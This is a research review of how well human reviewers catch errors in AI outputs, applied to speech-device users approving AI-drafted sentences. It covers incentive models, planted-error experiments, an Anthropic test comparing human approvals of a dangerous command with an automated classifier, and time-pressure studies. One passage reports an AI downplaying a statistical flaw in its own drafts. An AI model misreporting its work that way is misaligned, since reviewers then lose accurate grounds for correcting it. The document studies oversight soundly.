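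Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, restate the argument in a more general form. A supervisor chooses an effort level *a*, which costs her *c*(*a*) and gives her a catch rate of *q*(*a*). The employer cannot see her effort and pays her according to whether the final answers are right. In the simplest case, she gets *R* for each correct answer. Her expected pay per answer is then *R*[1 − *e*(1 − *q*(*a*))]. A little more effort raises it by *R·e·q′*(*a*) and costs her *c′*(*a*). She stops where the two are equal, so the payment needed to sustain a given effort is

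*R* = *c′*(*a*) / (*e·q′*(*a*)).

If errors become ten times rarer, *R* must become ten times larger to maintain the same catch rate. Yin and colleagues illustrate their payment scheme with the functions *q*(*a*) = *a* and *c*(*a*) = *a*²/2, which here give *R* = *a*/*e*. A catch rate of 70 percent then requires a payment of 7 units per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, and 70 units when it is wrong 1 percent of the time. The supervisor's effort costs her about a quarter of a unit in both cases. The employer must pay more in the second case because a supervisor who approved everything unread would still be paid for 99 answers out of 100.

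Yin and colleagues prove that, even under more elaborate schemes, the pay needed to motivate a supervisor grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection if it depends only on the accuracy of the final answers. The proof assumes that the supervisor is rational, knows the AI's error rate and cares only about pay and effort. It does not apply if the employer plants errors and pays her for catching them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists other ways a firm might respond, such as accepting occasional failures or preferring a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

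There is some evidence that people do save effort in this way. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so making less effort did not mean they trusted it blindly.

### What changes when the reviewer is the speaker

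Most AAC users have no employer paying them to check their own sentences, so the problem of paying for effort that nobody can see does not arise, but the same arithmetic applies. Let *H* be the harm to the speaker when a faulty sentence goes out, measured in the same units as effort. A little more effort is then worth *e·H·q′*(*a*) to her, where *H* replaces the payment and *e* is still the error rate. A personal stake makes her more vigilant at any given error rate, but her vigilance still falls as the drafts improve.

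With the same simple functions, her catch rate is *e·H*, up to a maximum of 100 percent. If *H* is 14 units, the model gives these figures:

| Faulty drafts | Catch rate | Faulty drafts spoken per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 15.0 |
| 4% | 56% | 17.6 |
| 3% | 42% | 17.4 |
| 2% | 28% | 14.4 |
| 1% | 14% | 8.6 |

A modest improvement in the generator leads to more faulty sentences, but a large improvement leads to fewer. The turning point depends on the functions. The speaker is better off at every step down the table, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the extra harm. Her listeners may not be better off if they are the ones who act on the faulty sentences.

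*H* varies from sentence to sentence, and she often knows which sentences matter. She can read a sentence about her medication twice and approve a remark about the weather at a glance, so her overall catch rate may understate how well she guards against serious errors. Experiments on visual search suggest that stakes affect attention. Kunar and colleagues found that untrained people missed fewer tumors in breast X-rays after reading a passage that stressed the medical importance of the task, with no detectable rise in false alarms. But each group had only 20 people, and signing a pledge to do their best had no such benefit with the X-rays. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) found that rewards also reduced the low-prevalence effect.

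The speaker also benefits from approving the AI's output, because it lets her answer while the conversation is still on the subject. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person overseeing an AI should not benefit when its output is approved. The speaker cannot meet this recommendation by handing the review to someone neutral, because nobody else knows what she means.

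The incentive model also assumes that correcting a fault takes no extra effort once a reviewer has found it. A speaker, however, has to decide whether the fault is serious enough to justify slowly typing a replacement. Her catch rate therefore depends on whether she notices a fault and whether she chooses to correct it, and closer attention helps only with noticing.

Speakers are also unlikely to respond alike. In a related model of workers who decide how much AI output to verify, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) find that arbitrarily small differences in the ability to verify can produce sharply different behavior. If this also holds for speakers, two users who read almost equally well could have very different catch rates, and an average would not be accurate for either of them.

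A speaker does not know her device's error rate, so she has to estimate it from the faults she notices, which make up a share *e·d* of the drafts. If 5 percent of drafts are faulty and she catches 70 percent of those, she would estimate an error rate of 3.5 percent. In the simple model, that estimate justifies a catch rate of only 49 percent, so she would notice fewer faults and lower her estimate again. If nothing else corrected her, she would eventually stop checking. A listener's puzzled look can break the cycle, but only when the faulty sentence sounds wrong to the listener.

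## Experiments on whether reviewers catch planted errors

Usage logs do not show how many errors a reviewer missed, so experimenters insert known errors into outputs and check whether reviewers catch them. Some of the experiments below instead used errors that an AI had made on its own, in tasks where the researchers knew the right answer. The reviewers judged replies to patients, medical advice, software commands and scores for teaching videos.

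### Doctors reviewing drafted replies

Many hospitals use language models to draft doctors' replies to patients' written questions. TechTarget reported in 2024 that researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham had concluded that these drafts could reduce clinicians' workload, but only if a clinician reviewed each one before it was sent. This review helps patients only if clinicians catch errors in the drafts.

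Biro and colleagues tested this in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes how 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a typo in a drug name, outdated COVID-19 vaccination guidance, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

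At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Five noticed the problem in the reply about the child. That draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, so a physician had to go back to the patient's message and recognize what the advice left out. But most physicians also missed the typo, which was visible on the screen.

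Seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft changed something and still sent the error. Counting their edits as catches would have made this gate look much more reliable than it was.

Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, 95 percent found its drafts helpful and 80 percent said the drafts reduced their mental workload. Fewer called the drafts accurate (70 percent) or safe to use (75 percent). Of the 15 physicians who called them safe, at least 14 had just sent a reply with an error in it, so reviewers' confidence in a gate is evidently a poor guide to what they let through.

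Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were sound. That may be part of the explanation, but four in 18 drafts had faults, which is probably too many for the low-prevalence effect to explain the result fully. Neither summary mentions a time limit. The physicians may have been less careful than at work because the patients were fictitious, although at work they would also have had more interruptions.

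A bigger problem is that all 20 physicians worked from drafts. Some might have missed the signs of a blood clot even without a draft, so the drafts may not have caused every miss.

### How much of a miss the AI causes

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with a computer-simulated patient. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions only in a randomly chosen portion of them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8 percent of the time if they could not.

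More than half of the apparent deference to the AI probably arose because the cases it got wrong were also hard for doctors. The remaining 17 points may be the effect of seeing the AI's suggestion, but the study was too small to rule out no effect. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult cases, and the authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomized trial with a clearer result. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's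 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on a test of diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The error-free group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the other group. The trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, so six are missing from the results, but the gap is large enough that including them probably wouldn't eliminate it.

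These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so they understate the drop in the other three. If the whole drop came from the altered cases, and those were no harder than the rest, then by a rough estimate the physicians still put the right diagnosis first in about 62 percent of them, well above the one-third catch rate for drafted replies. One likely reason is that these physicians had to produce a diagnosis themselves and could ignore the AI, whereas Biro's physicians started with a finished reply that needed only a click.

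A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave all 72 of its AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw cues about how far to trust each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the others. This suggests that some physicians who followed the bad advice knew enough to do better but had not checked it carefully enough.

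### Reviewers who already had an answer

A speaker often has some idea of what she wants to say before the drafts appear. The closest parallel is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions on their own, looked at an AI's answer with the sources it cited, and then kept or changed their answer. The AI's mistakes were genuine rather than planted.

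In 48 instances, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these, or 64.6 percent. They kept it in 23 of the 25 instances where they judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

The comparison is not randomized because it relies on the physicians' own judgments of the sources. Wrong answers with convincing citations may have belonged to harder questions. Overall, the AI did more good than harm, leading physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and change 23 right ones to wrong ones. But physicians who had recorded a correct answer minutes earlier abandoned it about a third of the time when the AI gave a different answer.

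Experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones but still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8 percent of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 45.5 percent. When it was correct, both groups rated about 80 percent correctly.

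### Testers approving software commands

The largest of these experiments gave the worst result for human review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of Claude Code, an assistant that writes software and asks the user's permission before it runs commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing harmful would run if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not that it concerned their approvals.

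The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they stopped. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the classifier's catch rate by about half a percentage point.

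Anthropic has an interest in this result, which it published when announcing that the automated check would replace permission requests as the default for many customers. That change also lets its product work for longer without stopping. The announcement gives no false-rejection rate for either the testers or the software in this experiment. That rate matters because a useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

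The testers also had little reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if the test environment had been ruined. A programmer with three years of work on the same machine has much more to lose. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore probably too low for people with a real stake, but how much too low is unknown.

The decline over a session may be more useful than the overall rate. Early in a session, testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they stopped about 5 percent, while the automated check's performance stayed the same throughout. Even the early rate is below the minimum that Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer.

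But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people and don't show that any one person's catch rate fell. Testers who got through 50 requests before the swap may have been faster and more careless from the start, and the vendor did not explain in the announcement how it chose when to make the swap.

Even if the decline is real, it could come from tiredness or from learning. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good evidence that the next one is harmless too. Learning would be more worrying for someone who uses a speech device every day, because rest would restore a tired reviewer but do little for one who had learned to expect no trouble.

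### Noticing a fault without correcting it

In the studies of drafts and commands, a reviewer who approved a fault might have either missed it or seen it and approved it anyway. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured these two cases separately in *EduPanel*. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos on their own. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

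The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original, and a check confirmed that an expert could verify 26 of these planted errors from the video. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but did not mention the planted errors. The experts caught 44 percent, if disagreement counts as a catch. They also disagreed with 10 percent of the sound scores, which makes this one of the few studies here with a false-rejection rate as well as a catch rate.

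The experts caught larger errors more often. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were two points off, 41 percent at three points and 55 percent at four. A four-point error puts the AI's score at the wrong end of the five-point scale, yet the experts let almost half of these pass. Some of the misses may be differences of opinion, because the experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores.

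The experts revised 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17 percent where it was sound. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad output without changing their ratings.

Experts openly disagreed with fewer than half of the planted errors, but the errors did very little damage. An expert who had already given a video the right score properly rejected the AI's score by leaving their own unchanged. Of the roughly 66 ratings that experts revised alongside planted errors, 17 percent moved toward the wrong score, which is about 11 out of 312 ratings.

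When the experts did nothing, their own earlier scores stood, which protected them from the AI's errors. At an approval gate for speech or patient messages, a reviewer who changes nothing and presses the button usually releases the AI's words. If EduPanel's scores had gone out unless an expert altered them, experts who revised only a fifth of the time would have released most of the planted errors. They might have revised more often under that arrangement, but nobody has tested it.

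People can also sense that an output is poor without knowing how to correct it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer from a language model tended to rate it as neutral or bad, but their second attempts at the diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse. Seeing the model's reasoning did not help. The estimates are so imprecise that only their direction is informative.

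A speaker rarely has this problem, since she knows what she meant. Her difficulty is the effort of correcting errors. The man who uses a speech BCI at home rated his own sentences, so he knew which ones were wrong, but he corrected only a little over a quarter of those that were not right at first. Researchers measuring catch rates for speech should therefore count the errors a speaker notices separately from those she corrects. Otherwise they may recommend warnings for someone who needs a faster way to edit.

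### Research runs in which human checks contained failures

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, report a much better result for human gates. They had AI systems carry out 280 small social science studies, from choosing the question through the analysis to drafting a paper. In the main comparison of 200 runs, the AI produced a serious failure in 72 percent of runs without human checks and 16 percent of runs with three human gates. Three experts judged the results without knowing which version had produced each study.

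The gates do not account for all of the improvement, because the two versions also differed in how they handled data. In the ungated version, the AI wrote its own code for the calculations, while in the gated version it had to use fixed, reproducible programs. Zhu and colleagues separated the two changes in a further 80 runs. Human gates lowered failures from 7 in 20 runs to 4 in 20 with the fixed programs, and from 14 in 20 to 9 in 20 without them.

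In total, 21 of 40 runs failed without human gates and 13 of 40 failed with them. The gates removed about 38 percent of the failures, close to the catch rates for patient replies and video scores. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. But if the estimate is roughly right, these reviewers were not unusually good at finding errors. The system as a whole did well because the fixed programs left them fewer errors to find.

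Their working conditions were also better. For each study, a reviewer decided whether the question was worth pursuing, whether the method could show cause and effect, and whether to publish the result. Reviewers made the first two decisions before they could see the final results, so an exciting finding could not sway those decisions. Reviewers who approve dozens of individual commands don't have that advantage.

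The reviewers also had evidence independent of the AI's account of its work. One study examined whether a rural health insurance program in China had reduced inflammation by comparing rural people with urban ones. This method works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the program began, and a fixed statistical test showed that they were not. The AI played the problem down in its early drafts, later rounds of AI criticism gave it more weight, and the human researcher refused to approve the study at the last gate.

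Refusing a paper wasted little time or money. A run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost about a dollar, and nobody was waiting for the paper. Zhu and colleagues also counted a refusal because of a detected flaw as a success, which explains why only 16 of the 100 gated runs in the main experiment counted as failures, although 35 failed the test for sound causal reasoning. A human had presumably withheld the study in at least 19 of those 35 runs.

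That is a fair way to count if the aim is to keep bad research out of print. But the results don't count sound studies that a reviewer wrongly turned down, so they don't show the harm the gates may do. The researchers also did not plant errors or measure how long reviewers spent at each gate, so the experiment cannot give a catch rate in the strict sense.

### What carries over to speech

The figures below do not all measure the same thing. Where a study did not measure whether reviewers corrected or declined a faulty output, the last column gives the nearest equivalent.

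| Study | Task | Reviewer | Error type | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, in PcMED Project | Replies to patients | 20 primary care physicians | Faults in 4 of 18 drafts | About 33% |
| Anthropic | Software commands | 1,053 paid testers | One planted dangerous command each | 13.6% |
| Dong and colleagues | Scores for teaching videos | 12 experts | 26 planted wrong scores | 44% (disagreed with the score) |
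| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology questions | 46 physicians | AI's own wrong answers | 64.6% (kept an answer that was already right) |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Simulated consultations | 13 family doctors | AI's own wrong suggestions | 44.2% (gave a different diagnosis) |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Mammogram ratings | 27 radiologists | 12 wrong suggestions in 40 | 19.8% to 45.5%, rising with experience |
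| Zhu and colleagues | AI-run research | Human researchers at three gates | AI's own errors | Not measured; gates removed about 38% of failures |

The rate was lowest in the task where faults were rarest, which is consistent with the low-prevalence effect. But the testers who reviewed commands also had the least at stake, so the table cannot show which factor mattered more.

None of these reviewers was checking words against their own intention, as a speaker does, and speakers may find some errors easier to catch for that reason. A physician needs medical knowledge to see that a reply about a stomach bug has missed ketoacidosis, but the man at lunch can tell without any special knowledge when a draft flatly contradicts something he has already decided. He will probably catch such contradictions more reliably than the reviewers in the table caught errors.

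The speaker's advantage shrinks when he has not decided what he wants to say. The physicians in Chanda's study had committed to an answer, and they still gave up a correct one in about a third of the instances where the AI was wrong. A speaker who has only a vague wish to be polite has less to check a draft against. If the draft mentions a real memory, such as an old fishing trip, the accurate detail might also make the rest of the sentence seem right, much as a plausible citation seemed to do for the physicians. That is a guess, since nobody has tested it with speakers.

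The finding that applies most directly to AI-assisted speech is that reviewers can edit a draft and still miss its errors. This depends on how people treat a nearly finished text, which is also what the speaker reviews, so she can fix a clumsy phrase at the start of a sentence and approve a mistake at the end. Speakers will probably also do poorly at catching omissions, since the doctors did poorly even though they could reread the patient's message, and a speaker has nothing like it.

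A decline over many approvals is plausible for speech but much less certain. A busy day of conversation may resemble a coding session with fifty permission requests, but other people's turns break up the day, and their reactions sometimes expose a mistake. The testers' rates of 17 and 5 percent should not be applied to AAC users, who have to live with what their devices say.

The conditions that helped Zhu's reviewers are the hardest to reproduce in conversation. A user preparing a talk for next week can decide on her main points first, check the draft against them and discard it if it is wrong. But when her sister asks whether to get the car, she has nothing separate to check the draft against and no time to start again.

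## Review with unlimited time and review during live conversation

The tablet has no time limit, so the man at lunch could review his draft for an hour. But his sister is waiting with her coat on, and after a few seconds she will probably repeat the question or decide for him. If the first draft looks fine at a glance, he may approve it even sooner.

"Unlimited time" can therefore mean that the system sets no time limit, that the other person will wait through a long pause, or that the reviewer spends a long time checking. Removing a time limit changes only the first of these, so his sister may still be impatient and he may still stop reading before the end of the sentence.

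Most of the evidence on how time affects review comes from online experiments in which people checked an AI's advice about puzzles, meals or school records. Less evidence comes from conversation, mainly a small study of people using communication aids to joke and one user's account of the moments he has missed.

### How long it takes to read a draft

People typing on an AAC device average 2 to 10 words a minute, according to *Empowering AAC users using AI*, the website of the AI for AAC research project. At 10 words a minute, a 20-word reply takes two minutes to type. If the man at lunch reads 240 words a minute, he can read one 20-word draft in five seconds and three in 15. Another guest, speaking at 150 words a minute, would need eight seconds to say the reply.

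The draft saves him almost two minutes, but the gap between speakers is usually well under a second, and he reads four words per second. Reading all 20 words takes him five seconds, so he can't check the whole draft and still answer at the normal pace. Even if he takes four seconds to answer, he will miss any mistake in the last four words.

These figures are also optimistic because they leave out the time the model takes to write and the time he takes to compare the draft with what he meant. But a short draft such as "Yes, please" takes half a second to read, so the problem mostly affects longer replies.

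### What happens when reviewers hurry

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people solve logic puzzles for 20 minutes. Each puzzle listed a sick alien's symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine. Most participants saw an AI's recommendation on some or all of the puzzles. The recommended medicine was the best choice about 60 percent of the time, effective but not the best about 20 percent of the time, and wrong the rest of the time.

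Some participants also saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. When it ran out, the numbers turned red and went below zero, but participants could still take as long as they liked. Among people who saw the recommendation together with the puzzle, those with the countdown took 41 seconds on average, compared with 76 for those without it. They also gave the AI's answer in 59 percent of the cases where a better one existed, compared with 41 percent for those without the countdown. The nearest equivalent of a catch rate was therefore 41 percent with the countdown and 59 percent without it.

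This is closer to the situation at lunch than a hard limit would be, because nothing forces the man to tap either. Half of the AI's faulty recommendations would still have worked, so some of these participants may have settled for a good enough answer, as speakers do with a draft that is slightly off.

Relying on the AI under time pressure was reasonable, because it raised scores more with the countdown than without it, even though people in a hurry let more of its errors through. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who had no AI scored an average of 0.66 without the countdown and 0.51 with it. People who saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle scored 0.77 without the countdown and 0.74 with it. It may be similarly reasonable for an AAC user to rely on drafts more heavily in conversation than at her desk.

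Other participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. With the countdown running, they followed its faulty recommendations 44 percent of the time, 15 percentage points less often than people who saw the recommendation immediately. They also took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, which is more than most conversations allow for one reply.

Swaroop and colleagues also cite work by Cao and others on people who gave their own answer first and then had only a short time to consider the AI's advice. These people usually relied on the AI less, because they could keep their own answer without doing anything. An AAC user would still have to type her own answer, so a shortage of time favors the AI's draft instead.

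### When more time helps

More time did help in an experiment by Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. Forty-seven people predicted whether students would pass or fail a class while seeing an AI's prediction for each one. The researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction in eight of the 36 cases. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on sooner.

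Participants rejected 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25 seconds, a gain of a little over one percentage point per extra second. They disagreed with roughly 10 percent of the other predictions at both time limits, so the extra time did not make them more likely to disagree in general.

But the extra time seems to have helped participants mainly with errors they knew enough to recognize. The AI was also wrong in about a quarter of the cases that the researchers had left alone. Participants rejected only about a tenth of the predictions in those cases, so even with 25 seconds they can't have caught more than about 40 percent of the natural errors. Speakers may also gain little from extra time when a draft contains a date or other fact that they can't check from memory.

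Participants could not leave early, but only 15 of the 47 said afterward that they frequently used all the time they had. The physicians who reviewed drafted replies to patients had no reported time limit, and most of them missed any given error.

A larger experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, with 479 people, gave a less encouraging result. The researchers gave participants some information about the students that they withheld from the AI. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people who worked alone for up to 25 seconds got 61.8 percent right, while people who had the same time but also saw the AI's wrong prediction got 37.5 percent right. That was barely better than the roughly 36 percent for people who saw the prediction and had 17.5 seconds on average.

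Extra time therefore did little to undo the effect of seeing a wrong suggestion. Accuracy rose to 43.8 percent when people with extra time also saw a label saying that the AI's confidence was low. No group saw the label without the extra time, so the label may have caused most of the increase.

When Rastogi and colleagues gave participants more time only for the doubtful cases, without explaining why, participants also became less willing to accept the AI's confident predictions. The researchers suspect that people came to distrust the AI because the long pauses always came with its weakest predictions. A speech device that held back only its doubtful drafts might similarly make a user distrust the good ones.

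### Delays that people cannot skip

A designer can also make people wait before they see the AI's suggestion, so that they start thinking for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI made suggestions but misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the time.

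Some participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. Others had to click a button to see it, and others had to answer on their own first. The researchers compared these three designs combined with designs that showed the suggestion immediately. When the AI was wrong, 48 percent of people followed it to the wrong ingredient with the three designs, compared with 64 percent with the immediate ones. For the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, the figures were 26 and 30 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

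The experiment did not detect a difference between the three designs, so it does not establish that waiting works by itself. None of the designs fully protected people from the AI's mistakes. In cases where the AI was wrong, people with no AI picked the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people who had to wait, click or answer before seeing the suggestion, and 8 percent for people who saw it at once.

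A pause after the suggestion is instead meant to make people consider advice they have already seen. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested slowing the interaction when people trusted a simulated AI too much or too little. The participants were laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. In each of 30 rounds, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI.

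The doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8 percent when it was lower. Slowing the interaction made people less likely to accept bad advice, but it did not stop them from rejecting good advice when their trust was low. So a delay seems to help reviewers who would approve too easily but do little for those who are already suspicious.

Using such pauses selectively would be hard outside the laboratory. Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants for a trust rating every time, and their estimates of trust from behavior alone were too inaccurate to rely on. During a live conversation, a person using a tablet to speak cannot stop to rate their trust in it before each reply.

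The benefit of a delay may also depend on how much time people have. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites an experiment in which early access to a language model improved people's critical thinking when they were short of time but could impair it when they had enough. It also cites a study by Qin and others in which writers who thought of ideas on their own before getting AI help produced more original work than those who had help from the start. If both findings hold for speech, thinking first would suit a prepared talk, while a user in a fast conversation may do better seeing drafts right away.

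Delays can be too long as well as too short. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work in which people skimmed when the interaction slowed them too little and found it a burden when it slowed them too much. It also describes research suggesting that people match their pace to the system's, so very short waits rush them into errors. An AAC device that produces drafts instantly could therefore rush its user into errors even when the listener is patient.

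Conversation already includes a delay like the 30-second wait, while the model writes its drafts. The man at lunch can use that moment to decide whether he wants a lift, and then compare the drafts with his decision. Faster models will shorten the delay, which helps him reply in time but gives him less chance to decide before he sees the drafts.

### Giving up control to land a joke

Jokes require good timing, because a late one can be worse than none. To study them, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (*Why So Serious?*, 2025) interviewed seven AAC users and then had five of them try four AI tools for making humorous remarks. Weinberg conducted the interviews using his own communication device.

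Six of the seven interviewees said the window for a funny comment is short and that they always feel they are falling behind. To cope, some shortened their comments, one signaled that a remark was coming, and one let other people keep talking while he typed because he felt his slowness made them anxious. When the researchers asked which mattered more in a joke, three chose timing and four chose expressing it the way they wanted.

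The four tools listened to the conversation and differed in how much the user contributed:

| Tool | What the user does before a joke appears | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Full-auto | Nothing | The user can play it, edit it or ask for another |
| Keywords | Can pick keywords taken from the conversation | The user can play it, edit it or ask for another |
| Context bubbles | Can pick remarks from the transcript, then keywords | The user chooses from several jokes and can edit the choice |
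| Wizard | Picks keywords, then ideas associated with them | The user chooses from three jokes, and the device speaks the choice at once |

Each participant used the tools in made-up conversations with a researcher, such as ordering a pizza or shopping for a costume. The conversations lasted about 6 to 12 minutes.

Participants liked the full-auto tool more than the researchers expected. Of the four people who tried it, three rated it effective and one was neutral. Weinberg and colleagues conclude that AAC users will give up some control over their words when timing is critical. In earlier studies, AAC users hesitated to hand decisions to an AI, but those users were not under time pressure.

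The context-bubble tool gave users more control than full-auto and still received the best ratings for timing, with four of the five participants positive and one neutral, so the ratings do not show a simple trade-off between control and speed. It also did best at matching what users meant. Users could go straight to the remark they wanted to joke about, whereas with full-auto they might have to reject several jokes before a suitable one came up. Taking a few seconds to direct the model can save more time than that in reviewing its drafts. But two participants had trouble scrolling through the transcript with a joystick or their eyes, and nobody rated the tool as helpful for producing jokes.

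Participants reviewed the jokes very differently. One, who has a mild motor disability and types on a keyboard, asked the full-auto tool for a new joke at least 24 times, used only three of its suggestions and edited all three. Another, who has a profound motor disability, used a suggestion twice, each time taking the first one offered and leaving it unchanged. A researcher operated the screen for her.

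A contrast between two people is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if people review less when rejecting a draft takes more effort. A third participant, who types with his eyes, does not fit the pattern. He ignored the full-auto suggestions and typed every comment himself, probably because his on-screen keyboard covered them.

When the researcher asked what she thought of pineapple on pizza, the participant who took the first suggestion let the AI reply that it was "unexpected, but strangely delicious". If she dislikes pineapple, she approved a false statement about herself, though the draft still served its purpose if she only wanted a quick laugh. We can't tell which from the study, because the researchers asked participants how well the tools matched their intentions but did not check individual jokes against what the speaker meant.

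The willingness to give up control may also be specific to jokes. In *The AI That Tells a Joke With You* (Robinson, 2025), Weinberg says that a quip keeps the conversation flowing and that "It is not so much about the joke itself." Users would probably read a message to a doctor more carefully. The researcher who played the other speaker was also probably more patient than a group of friends would be, so the study may understate how much people hurry in real life.

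### Sentences that never get spoken

Gavin Clifton, an author and AAC user, describes the effects of slow composition in Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn’t Wait*, which he wrote after an online meeting in July 2026. By the time he has built a sentence letter by letter, he writes, the conversation may have moved on three topics. He then deletes the sentence or says something shorter, something he saved earlier, or something already out of date.

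Clifton uses Smart Prompt, a Smartbox tool that can turn a few keywords into relaxed conversational sentences. He takes seriously the worry that AI may put words in a disabled person's mouth, but he argues that the slow version of himself was not authentic either, because his humor depends on timing. On his account, checking every word can also misrepresent a speaker by making a quick and funny person seem quiet.

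His experience shows a gap in how researchers measure approval gates. If he deletes a sound sentence because the moment has passed, the catch rate does not change, since the sentence contained no error. The deletion isn't quite a false rejection either, because he didn't object to the words. A device could therefore get a perfect score even if its user says almost nothing.

Clifton wants to decide for himself when to be fast and when to be slow. He also co-leads a group that writes songs with eye-gaze and switch devices, without AI composition, where he considers slowness part of the method. For author talks in schools, he prepares answers to questions children are likely to ask, so he can check the words at leisure and still deliver them quickly. Five of the seven people whom Weinberg and colleagues interviewed also save phrases in advance. Saved phrases work for predictable questions, but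 people can't prepare replies to unexpected remarks.

This is one person's account, and he says he is still new to the tool. He does not report how often its drafts are wrong or how carefully he reads them. His account is good evidence of what users lose by taking their time, but not of how many errors they let through when they hurry.

### Why an untimed test may flatter a gate

Suppose a researcher gives AAC users 100 drafts with planted errors and unlimited time to review them, and they catch 59 percent. If conversation lowered that figure as much as the countdown did in the alien puzzles, they would catch 41 percent, and the share of faulty drafts they spoke would rise from 41 to 59 percent with no change in the device. The puzzle figures should not be applied directly to speech, but they show how much an untimed test could overstate the share of errors users catch in conversation, even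 if everyone in the test behaved honestly.

An untimed test differs from live conversation in more than the time allowed. A participant reviewing drafts alone can give each one her full attention and reject a bad one without keeping anyone waiting. In conversation, part of her attention goes to the other person. Frisch and colleagues also note that eye tracking and brain-computer interfaces give users few chances to rest.

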